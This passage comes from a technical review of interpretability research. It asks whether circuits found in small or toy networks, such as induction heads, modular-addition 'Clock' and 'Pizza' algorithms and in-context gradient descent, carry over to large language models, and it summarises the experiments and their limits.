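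Many of the other features also depended on the transcoder's random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on that layer with different starting weights. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, roughly 30% of the features in one had a close match in the other. With a million features each, only about 2% did. A larger copy can therefore fit better while adding few features that would reappear in a second copy.

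A replacement that reproduces an MLP's output more accurately can still match the original model's behaviour less closely. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction, then built a replacement model from only the most active neurons. It reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's.

They also looked briefly at cross-layer transcoders for two small models. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, which fits the concern about shortcuts. But these measurements don't show how often a copy would mispredict the effect of an ablation, because a feature spread across many neurons could be real without resembling any one of them, and the Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes.

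Some features do correspond to working parts of the original network. Earlier research had traced addition in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and ablating their contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

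## Do attention heads found in small models do the same job in large ones?

Induction heads are the most closely studied case of a finding carried over from small transformers to large ones. Researchers found them in two-layer networks in 2021, and the next year proposed that they account for most in-context learning in models of any size. Later experiments confirmed that larger models have induction heads, but did not confirm that these heads account for most of the models' in-context learning.

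### The original circuit

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found the circuit in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The circuit is the pair of heads from the A B C A B example, a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. The induction head finds C by matching the token before it, so the circuit also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

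Elhage and colleagues worked this out from the weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues could not do the same for models with MLPs, so in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and must increase the predicted probability that the same token comes next.

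Researchers can use this definition to look for induction heads in any model whose weights they have, but a head can meet it without the original circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different circuit in GPT-2, where an early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The induction head then attends to the token after the copy. Finding induction heads in GPT-2 is therefore not enough to conclude that it has a previous-token head.

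### The claim about large models

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads also match and copy tokens that are only similar in meaning, and that this accounts for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Their evidence came from 34 transformers, including full-scale models with up to 13 billion parameters.

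| Line of evidence | Small models (one to six layers) | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form just as the token-loss difference jumps | Correlation | Correlation, with few snapshots of training |
| Changing the architecture so that the heads form earlier also moves the jump | Intervention | Weak, because they changed only one- and two-layer models |
| Ablating the heads reduces the token-loss difference | Causal | Not tested |
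| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Not assessed | A few examples |
| The way the heads work implies that they should help | Strong for some contribution | Moderate for some contribution |
| Measurements look alike from small models to large ones | Starting point for the comparison | Analogy |

In the second experiment, Olsson and colleagues let each head mix information about the preceding token into its matching step, so that a single layer could do what otherwise takes two. One-layer models, which normally show no jump, then showed one, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

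Ablating the induction heads in small models without MLPs removed nearly all of the token-loss difference. The researchers considered the ablations only suggestive for models with MLPs, where MLPs and attention can interact. They had no ablations for the full-scale models, and they warned that larger models have room for other combinations of heads, which might form at the same time as induction heads and matter more.

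### Larger models do have induction heads

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) finds these heads in all eight small open models tested. The top head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01. Ablating the top head made each model worse at copying. But ablating the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage or more, so the heads don't work alone even on this simple task.

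*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reported a small set of induction heads in OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model with 4,608 attention heads. The researchers ranked all the heads by estimated importance to 14 tasks and removed the least important first. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% were gone. The induction heads tended to be among the important ones, which seemed to support Olsson and colleagues. However, Bansal and colleagues never removed the induction heads on their own, so those heads might have been important for some other reason.

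### A rival explanation

Function vectors could be one such reason. When a prompt gives examples of a task, such as "hot, cold; tall, short", some heads write a vector that represents the task. Adding that vector to a prompt without examples can make the model produce antonyms. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), one of two papers that introduced the idea, reports that only some of the heads that write these vectors in the model GPT-J are induction heads.

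In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples to hide the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly labelled examples and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

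The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads hardly overlapped, and in seven models they had no heads in common. But function-vector heads usually had higher induction scores than about 90% of all heads, and vice versa. Ablating the top induction heads would therefore also remove some heads that carry function vectors. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated up to 20% of the heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other.

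They measured both the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model gives the right answer after seeing ten worked examples.

| Size of model | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | At 70 million parameters, both kinds of head matter about equally | Below 160 million, neither matters much more than random heads |
| Larger | Function-vector heads matter more, by a margin that grows with size. Above 1 billion, ablating induction heads does about as much harm as ablating random ones | Above 345 million, induction heads matter more, by a margin that shrinks with size |

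A researcher who studied only the 70-million-parameter model would have concluded that induction heads matter as much as function-vector heads for few-shot learning, which is false for the larger models. The results also seem at odds with Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads strongly affect the token-loss difference in small models. But the two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Olsson and colleagues' models had a different design, and Yin and Steinhardt left intact the heads that ranked highly for both functions.

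The comparison of few-shot accuracy is biased toward function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. They chose and tested heads on different tasks, which reduces the bias, but heads chosen for few-shot learning should still have an advantage at it.

Induction heads may also help function-vector heads form during training, which ablation after training can't detect. In Pythia, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no induction head had started out as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that models learn induction first because it is simpler, then build the function-vector mechanism from it. To test this, researchers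 would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

### How the measure affects the answer

The token-loss difference can miss a head that is useful throughout a text. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. These numbers and the effects of the two ablations below are invented.

| | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Difference |
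|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Without head A | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Without head B | 3.05 | 2.85 | 0.20 |

Removing head A does more harm than removing head B at both positions, but the difference between the two positions makes head A look irrelevant and head B look responsible for half of in-context learning.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models of about 3 billion parameters. After the first few tokens, ablating function-vector heads raised the loss by a fairly steady amount. Ablating induction heads raised the loss less early in the text and more later. The token-loss difference therefore cancels much of what function-vector heads contribute.

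The measure also hides most of what models gain from size. Olsson and colleagues found a difference of about 0.4 in all their models with more than one layer, from tiny ones to one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted tokens better at every position, but they gained most of this advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measure begins. A mechanism that explains the difference in a small model may therefore do little to explain the abilities that make large models useful.

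How a model's layers are built, as well as its size, can change how much induction heads matter. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 36-layer model with a looped model, which reuses a block of layers, and a grown model, which starts with four layers and adds more by duplicating some of them. All three trained on the same text in the same order. In each, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot learning and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But ablating larger shares of the induction heads reduced both measures more in the looped and grown models than in the ordinary one.

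The grown model started as a small four-layer network, and ten of the large model's twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads in that network. An ordinary large model has no such link to a small one.

### Induction on words and patterns

Some heads seem to perform induction on whole words instead of single tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues looked for these heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025). A model may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head makes "ax" more likely before the model has reached "w", it is probably carrying information about the whole word. The researchers call such heads concept induction heads, and they found little overlap between the strongest of these and the strongest ordinary induction heads.

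Ablating the ordinary heads in Llama 2 stopped it from copying nonsense but not from translating words. Ablating the concept heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but not at exact copying. With 32 ordinary heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Two of the other models gave similar results, but the effect of ablating ordinary heads was less clear in Pythia.

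This partly supports the idea that large models match and copy by meaning. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that both repeated random tokens and attended to the right words when the model translated. Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that different heads usually do these two jobs, so a search based on random tokens would miss many heads that copy by meaning.

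Concept heads and function-vector heads also have different roles. Feucht and colleagues took the output of each kind of head from one translation prompt and inserted it into another. Inserting the concept heads' output changed the word the model translated but not the target language, while inserting the function-vector heads' output changed the language but not the word. A model needs to know both the word and the task to translate, so it makes little sense to ask which kind of head is responsible.

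*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests whether function vectors come from symbolic induction, in which attention heads apply a pattern such as ABA to any items. Earlier work had found that the heads that do this are largely the same ones that produce function vectors. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, adding the function vector for ABA to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. When the symbolic induction heads were ablated, adding the vector still brought accuracy to 65%, and for the pattern ABB the ablation made no difference. The vector can therefore replace much of what those heads normally supply, which is what we would expect if the vector is their output.

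If that is right, part of the dispute is about which heads count as induction heads. Under a broad enough definition, induction may well drive in-context learning in large models. But those heads would not be the ones that Olsson and colleagues identified by their copying behavior, and researchers could not use the original two-head circuit to predict the effect of ablating them.

Function-vector heads are a mixed group too. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that in three Pythia models, some candidate heads make the correct answer less likely. Ablating all the candidates together shows only their net effect, which can understate how much the helpful heads contribute.

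### The same algorithm in different heads

A finding about an algorithm can hold for longer than a finding about particular heads. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. They looked most closely at the name task used in the GPT-2 circuit searches, in which John and Mary go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name Mary. The circuit has roughly three stages:

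- Induction heads, and in most of the models also heads that detect repeated tokens, pick up the second "John".
- Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end, while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost that role at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model continued to do the task well. A claim about that head's role would have become false during the training of a single model.

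Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm had changed. They altered the output of one group of heads, allowed only a chosen later group to respond, and measured the effect on the answer. They compared this with the effect of altering everything that could influence the later group. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the total effect at each stage and more than 70% at the last stage. These shares stayed fairly stable through training in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

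Models of different sizes also developed the relevant heads after training on similar amounts of text, much as Trott found for previous-token heads. But the smallest of these models didn't use the heads that detect repeated tokens, and larger models generally had larger circuits. Copy-suppression heads helped with the task in Pythia but hurt performance in the original study of GPT-2, so even a correctly identified type of head can have the opposite effect on a task in another family of models.

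Tigges and colleagues studied only the Pythia family and chose tasks that small models can do, and both choices probably make transfer between model sizes more likely. Tigges and colleagues expect that results may be less consistent on harder tasks, which allow more algorithms.

### A task that small models could not do

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The model chose the correct letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing among four options. The smaller model therefore had no working circuit for this task that could serve as a surrogate.

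The researchers applied methods developed on small models directly to the large one. They found that 45 of its 5,200 attention heads and MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter. They then ran the model on one question while replacing these components' activity with their activity from another question that had a different answer. The model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the second question, so the components help determine the answer.

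Lieberum and colleagues found that the most important heads attended directly to the correct letter, after other heads had gathered information from the text of the right answer. They had thought that the model might instead copy each letter to the text of its answer, then attend to the right text and retrieve the letter, much as an induction head retrieves a token.

The "correct letter" heads seemed to pick out something like "the second item in the list", and a version of their attention reduced to three dimensions worked just as well on normal questions. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The methods worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, but they only partly explained the last part of one circuit.

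### How large a model has each claim been tested on?

The table gives the largest model in which any of these studies tested each claim by intervention.

| Claim | Largest model | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference | Small attention-only transformers, up to six layers | Olsson and colleagues |
| Pythia models of different sizes use a similar algorithm to choose the right name | 2.8 billion parameters | Tigges and colleagues |
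| Induction heads affect the token-loss difference more than function-vector heads do | 7 billion | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot learning | 7 billion | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Induction heads are needed to copy nonsense text | 8 billion | Feucht and colleagues |
| A small set of components selects the letter in multiple-choice questions | 70 billion | Lieberum and colleagues |

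The original two-head circuit isn't in the table because the main evidence for it comes from reading the weights of two-layer networks. Barez and colleagues describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex but based on the same principle. Their description reasonably summarizes how the heads behave, but it doesn't identify which earlier heads an induction head in a large model depends on.

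None of these studies selectively ablated induction heads in a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Concluding that such heads matter little for few-shot learning in a frontier model therefore requires extrapolating a trend measured between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Kapl and colleagues' results make that extrapolation riskier, because the importance of these heads varied with how a model was built even when the training text was the same.

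## Do algorithms learned on toy tasks appear in language models?

Toy networks train on a single artificial task, so they differ from large language models more than small language models do. Researchers have made claims about language models based on two algorithms found in toy networks, one for adding numbers and one for learning from examples in the prompt. Parts of the addition algorithm reappear in language models, but there is little evidence that language models use the other one.

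### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 positions, where 112 is followed by 0. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which becomes 17 after subtracting 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs, but it got the remaining ones right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delay "grokking".

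Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds *a* and *b*:

1. It represents each number *n* by the cosine and sine of an angle, *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines these values to get the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*).
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for any other.
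4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds the scores.

For 70 + 60 with a frequency of 14, the angle for 70 is 14 × 70/113 turns, or 76/113 of a turn after dropping whole turns. The angle for 60 is 49/113 of a turn. They add up to 125/113 of a turn, or 12/113 after dropping a whole turn, which is also the angle for 17.

The network stores cosines and sines instead of angles, so it needs a trigonometric identity to add them:

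cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Here that gives (−0.47)(−0.91) − (−0.88)(0.41) ≈ 0.79, which is the cosine of 12/113 of a turn.

A single frequency barely separates some answers. At frequency 14, for example, 25 has almost the same angle as 17. The network used five frequencies, and the table shows the scores they give three possible answers when weighted equally, which is a slight simplification.

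| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The evidence that the network works this way is strong. A sum of five such cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output sharply increased the loss, while removing all the others reduced it. Nanda and colleagues cautioned that larger models use more circuits on harder tasks, and that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work.

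### A small change gives a different algorithm

Even on this task, not all networks learn the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention used Nanda and colleagues' method, now called the Clock. A network with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight, used a different method that Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza.

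The Pizza also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but it then averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction shows which "slice" contains the answer. The score for an answer *c* becomes:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor is close to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is near the centre and has no clear direction. A Pizza network should therefore be less certain about such pairs. When the researchers isolated one circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

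The Clock algorithm multiplies values from the two inputs, which attention makes easy. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which an MLP can compute. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention gradually from constant to ordinary, networks switched abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched only at stronger attention.

Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had circular representations of numbers by a strict test, compared with between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Many of these networks had weakened attention, so the percentages don't describe ordinary transformers. But they still make it risky to expect a language model with dozens of layers to use the Clock.

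A more general description may cover more of these networks, but it usually makes fewer detailed predictions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single algorithm at this higher level of abstraction.

### Circles in language models

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, but the last digit of a sum does. For example, 6 + 9 ends in 5, as in addition modulo 10. A language model could therefore use circles to compute the last digit, but it would need another method to find the size of the answer.

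Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, computes a sum's last digit and its approximate size in different ways after extra training on addition. They split each component's contribution to the answer into waves across the number line. High-frequency waves, which repeat every few numbers, especially every 2, 5 or 10, help identify the last digit. Low-frequency waves, which repeat over much longer ranges, give the approximate size. Zhou and colleagues also removed each kind of wave and measured accuracy.

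| Waves removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| Low-frequency, from MLPs | 35.9% |
| Low-frequency, from attention | 99.1% |
| High-frequency, from MLPs | 98.1% |
| High-frequency, from attention | 78.4% |
| High-frequency, from both | 27.1% |

The errors also fit this account. Without low-frequency waves in the MLPs, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still gave the right last digit. Without high-frequency waves in attention, its answers were off by less than 6.

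The same network trained on addition from random weights did not learn the high-frequency waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% when the researchers gave it the number representations of a model pretrained on ordinary text. So a toy network trained on ordinary sums would have been a worse guide to GPT-2-XL than Nanda and colleagues' network, although its task looks more similar.

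Zhou and colleagues suggest that commercial models may use the same features, because every wrong answer GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave in their test was off by a multiple of 10. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, since any method that gets the last digit right produces such errors, including written addition with a carrying mistake.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and no extra training on arithmetic. It describes each number by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. It calls this a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

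To test the helix in GPT-J, the researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with one calculated from the helix for the right number. At the best layer, this had 86% of the effect of inserting the model's own vector for the right number, compared with 73% for a general statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. The helix did worse than such a summary on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything these models represent about numbers.

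Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use the Clock. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the end of the prompt, MLPs in the middle layers produce the helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. That step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, since both begin with circles for the two numbers and end with the cosine and sine of their sum. The experiments therefore support the claim that the model uses some form of circular addition, but not that it uses the specific multiplication found in the toy network.

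### Many simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined two of the same models, GPT-J and a Pythia model, along with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or many simple rules, rather than a single algorithm. For example, one neuron in the smaller Llama model is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes those answers more likely. Other neurons respond when the first number is even. The rules can favour one answer when combined, though none is enough alone.

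About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of the smaller Llama model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a type of rule from a list they had drawn up. Ablating all the neurons for one type cut accuracy by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and usually by less on other problems. The model made mistakes because the relevant neurons' combined push towards the right answer was weaker, not because there were too few of them.

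Nikankin and colleagues regard the Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts may be more similar than they sound, because "the first number is even" is a pattern with period 2. When Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J's important neurons as sums of waves, the approximation preserved about 75% of the neurons' contribution to accuracy. A helix could describe how the model represents numbers, while the rules describe what individual neurons do with that representation. Again, both accounts fit much of the same evidence. However, if the model's separate rules do not amount to one systematic procedure, knowing the Clock algorithm would not help researchers predict which sums the model gets wrong.

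Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the answer is near 92, and another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the usual school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match what the researchers found.

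"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes one of the paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition as a lookup table, because the path's features match pairs of final digits to the final digit of the answer. This description is based on a cross-layer transcoder, a simplified copy of the model that can itself introduce lookups. The original model might instead rotate points around a circle, as some small networks trained on modular addition do.

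Interventions on the original model confirm that these features affect its predictions. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a journal reference. The model seems to add volume 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore reuses part of its addition mechanism in text that contains no written sum, something a network trained only on addition could not do.

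### Why finding waves is not enough

The periodic patterns now look much more common but less informative. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in other kinds of language model and in older word representations. The patterns appeared even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A network can therefore show the same patterns as the toy network without having learned to add.

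Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's remainder, such as its last digit (the remainder after dividing by 10), from a model's representation of the number. They trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and scored the classifier from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. For last digits, it scored 85 on a transformer but no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, although the period-10 wave was stronger in the LSTM's representations. They also proved that the wave is necessary for such a classifier to work but not sufficient, because the classifier can still fail if the representations of numbers with the same last digit differ too much in other ways.

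They then replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random, keeping only how common each number was. The waves remained, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The transformer developed a usable representation only when trained on numbers in meaningful contexts. Similar classifiers were almost perfect on models with up to 671 billion parameters, so this part of the finding, which concerns how models represent numbers rather than how they add them, holds at large scale.

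In models trained only on addition, the result depended on how numbers were split into tokens. When a long number is split into three-digit tokens, the model has to add modulo 1,000 to produce each token, and circles form reliably. When every number is a single token, other strategies also work, and whether circles form depends on the training algorithm. This probably explains why Zhou and colleagues' network, which used single-token numbers, didn't learn high-frequency waves from random weights.

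*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that a Llama model also uses its decimal features for concepts that repeat in a cycle, whereas a toy network trained to count months would naturally use a period of 12. The paper identified features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 on ordinary addition, then changed the model's answers to cyclic questions by altering those features. This is good evidence that the model reuses one mechanism for several tasks, but it could also have a separate circular representation of months that a search for features of ordinary addition missed.

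The toy task, modular addition, also never requires the network to carry a 1 to the next column. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises an account of long additions in which noise pushes an internal carry signal across a boundary, making a digit wrong by one. Researchers could not have predicted such errors by studying the network that adds modulo 113.

Overall, the representation of numbers transfers much better than the complete algorithm.

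| Part of the toy finding | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|
| Numbers have periodic representations | Strong, in many models and at large scale |
| Changing these representations changes the answer | Strong in several open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters |
| The model forms a circle for the sum | Good in three open models, though weaker in Llama than in the others |
| It combines the angles by multiplication | None of these studies isolated this step |
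| The periods can be almost any fraction of the modulus | Does not recur: the main periods follow decimal notation |
| One mechanism does the whole task | Does not recur: models also estimate size and use many specialised neurons |

### Learning from examples by gradient descent

A network normally learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce its error. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, but Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) that an attention layer can produce the same result as a step of gradient descent.

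Suppose the prompt contains *N* examples, each with an input *xᵢ* and an answer *yᵢ*. The task is to find weights *W* so that *Wx* predicts the answer to a new input. If *W* starts at zero and the error is half the average squared difference, one step with learning rate *η* gives

*W* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *yᵢxᵢ*ᵀ

The prediction for a new input *x* is therefore

*ŷ* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*(*xᵢ* · *x*)

An attention head can compute this sum directly by comparing the new input with each *xᵢ*, using the result to weight the corresponding *yᵢ*, and adding up the weighted values.

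For example, suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the query is 3. The head compares the query with each input by multiplying them, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Weighting the answers by these products and adding them gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. With a learning rate of 0.4 and two examples, the head multiplies this sum by 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 and outputs 6. One step of gradient descent from *W* = 0 gives *W* = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, which also predicts 2 × 3 = 6. The learning rate was chosen so that one step is enough. Usually an error remains, and a further layer can take another step to reduce it.

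The construction requires several things:

- **Linear attention:** the head uses the comparisons as they are. With ordinary attention, the head would average the answers of 2 and 4, so it could output only something between them.
- **Paired tokens:** each token contains both an input and its answer. In ordinary text these are usually separate tokens, so an earlier component would have to bring them together.
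- **A simple numerical task:** the answer is a linear function of the input, and the model minimises squared error.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained linear-attention transformers on many prompts of this kind, each with a different relationship to learn, the trained weights matched the construction, after allowing for the fact that different weight matrices can have the same effect when multiplied together. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) also proves its title's claim for one layer of linear attention. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes related work by Ahn and colleagues, in which the best single layer takes a step scaled differently in different directions, and additional layers can each take another step.

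Even in this setting, transformers may learn an algorithm other than gradient descent. Deqing Fu and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers trained on linear regression learn faster methods that also use the curvature of the error function. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, still describes the idea that each layer takes one gradient step as debated. As with modular addition, a network trained on a simple task may learn a different algorithm from the one researchers first had in mind.

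### The test on a pretrained model

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi asked whether the idea holds for a model trained on ordinary text. They compared putting examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt with using the same examples to update its weights by gradient descent.

The two methods changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and how well they agreed varied with the dataset and the number of examples. They also differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples. The one-step equation is a sum, so reordering the examples cannot change its result. But order can matter if a model learns from examples one at a time, so sensitivity to order doesn't rule out every form of gradient descent.

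Shen and colleagues also objected to the evidence from toy networks because these networks had been trained specifically to learn from examples in a prompt, whereas a language model acquires that ability while learning to predict text. They added that the weights in the theoretical constructions have properties that real models' weights lack. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

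This comparison is also limited because it updates all the weights of LLaMA-7B, whereas in the original construction attention mimics training a small linear model inside the network. A language model could do something like that even if its answers differ from those of a fully retrained model. The results count against the broad claim that prompting works like fine-tuning, but they don't rule out gradient-like steps in particular attention heads.

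Earlier work had reported similarities between prompting and fine-tuning in GPT models. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained models scored about as high on the similarity measures, although they could not learn from examples. The measures were therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism. The paper also noted that in ordinary gradient descent, the update to an early layer depends on the layers after it, but while a model reads a prompt, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A version of gradient descent that follows this order matched in-context learning better.

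*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with ordinary attention may learn to classify examples by kernel gradient descent, which allows more flexible comparisons between inputs. This weakens the objection that the original result depends on linear attention. But it is a theoretical argument about what transformers can learn to do, so it doesn't show what pretrained language models actually do.

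### Which differences mattered

For addition, the task and the training data seem to have mattered most. The toy finding transferred for the last digit, where the language model's task has the same structure because the digit wraps around like a clock. It didn't cover size or carrying, because modular addition involves neither. Fu and colleagues' experiments give the best evidence about data, since they changed the text but kept the network the same.

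Architecture also mattered, but researchers can't yet say how much. Changing the strength of attention switched toy networks between the Clock and the Pizza, and the LSTM was the architecture that failed to form usable representations in Fu and colleagues' tests. Nobody has isolated the combining step in a language model, so it is unclear whether the difference between the Clock and the Pizza matters there.

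For in-context learning, the main difference between the toy networks and language models was probably what they were trained to do. Each prompt in the toy setting contains a new relationship, so the network has to infer it from the examples. A language model given "hot, cold; tall, short" has already learned about opposites in training and may only need to recognise the task. The function-vector heads discussed in the previous section are consistent with this, since their output can replace the examples. A prompt with an invented numerical relationship would be a fairer test for gradient descent.

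The effect of sharing components among many tasks is the hardest to judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama both reuse parts of their addition mechanisms elsewhere, which suggests that sharing could favour general decimal features over a separate method for each task. But language models differ from the toy networks in their data, size and architecture, so these observations don't show that sharing caused the difference in algorithms. Researchers could test this by training the same small transformer on modular addition or regression prompts alone, then on mixtures with more and more ordinary text, and checking at each stage whether the original algorithm still forms.

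## Does the toy model of superposition describe large models?

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies how a network stores features, whereas the toy networks in the previous section learned an algorithm. Its network's only task is to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions than there are features, then recover them. Researchers have since used this model to explain why neurons in language models respond to unrelated things, to justify a set of tools for interpreting those models, and to predict how loss falls as models get wider. The evidence is much stronger for some of these uses than for others.

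### The toy model

The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compresses the list into *m* dimensions, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and the same matrix reads it back:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

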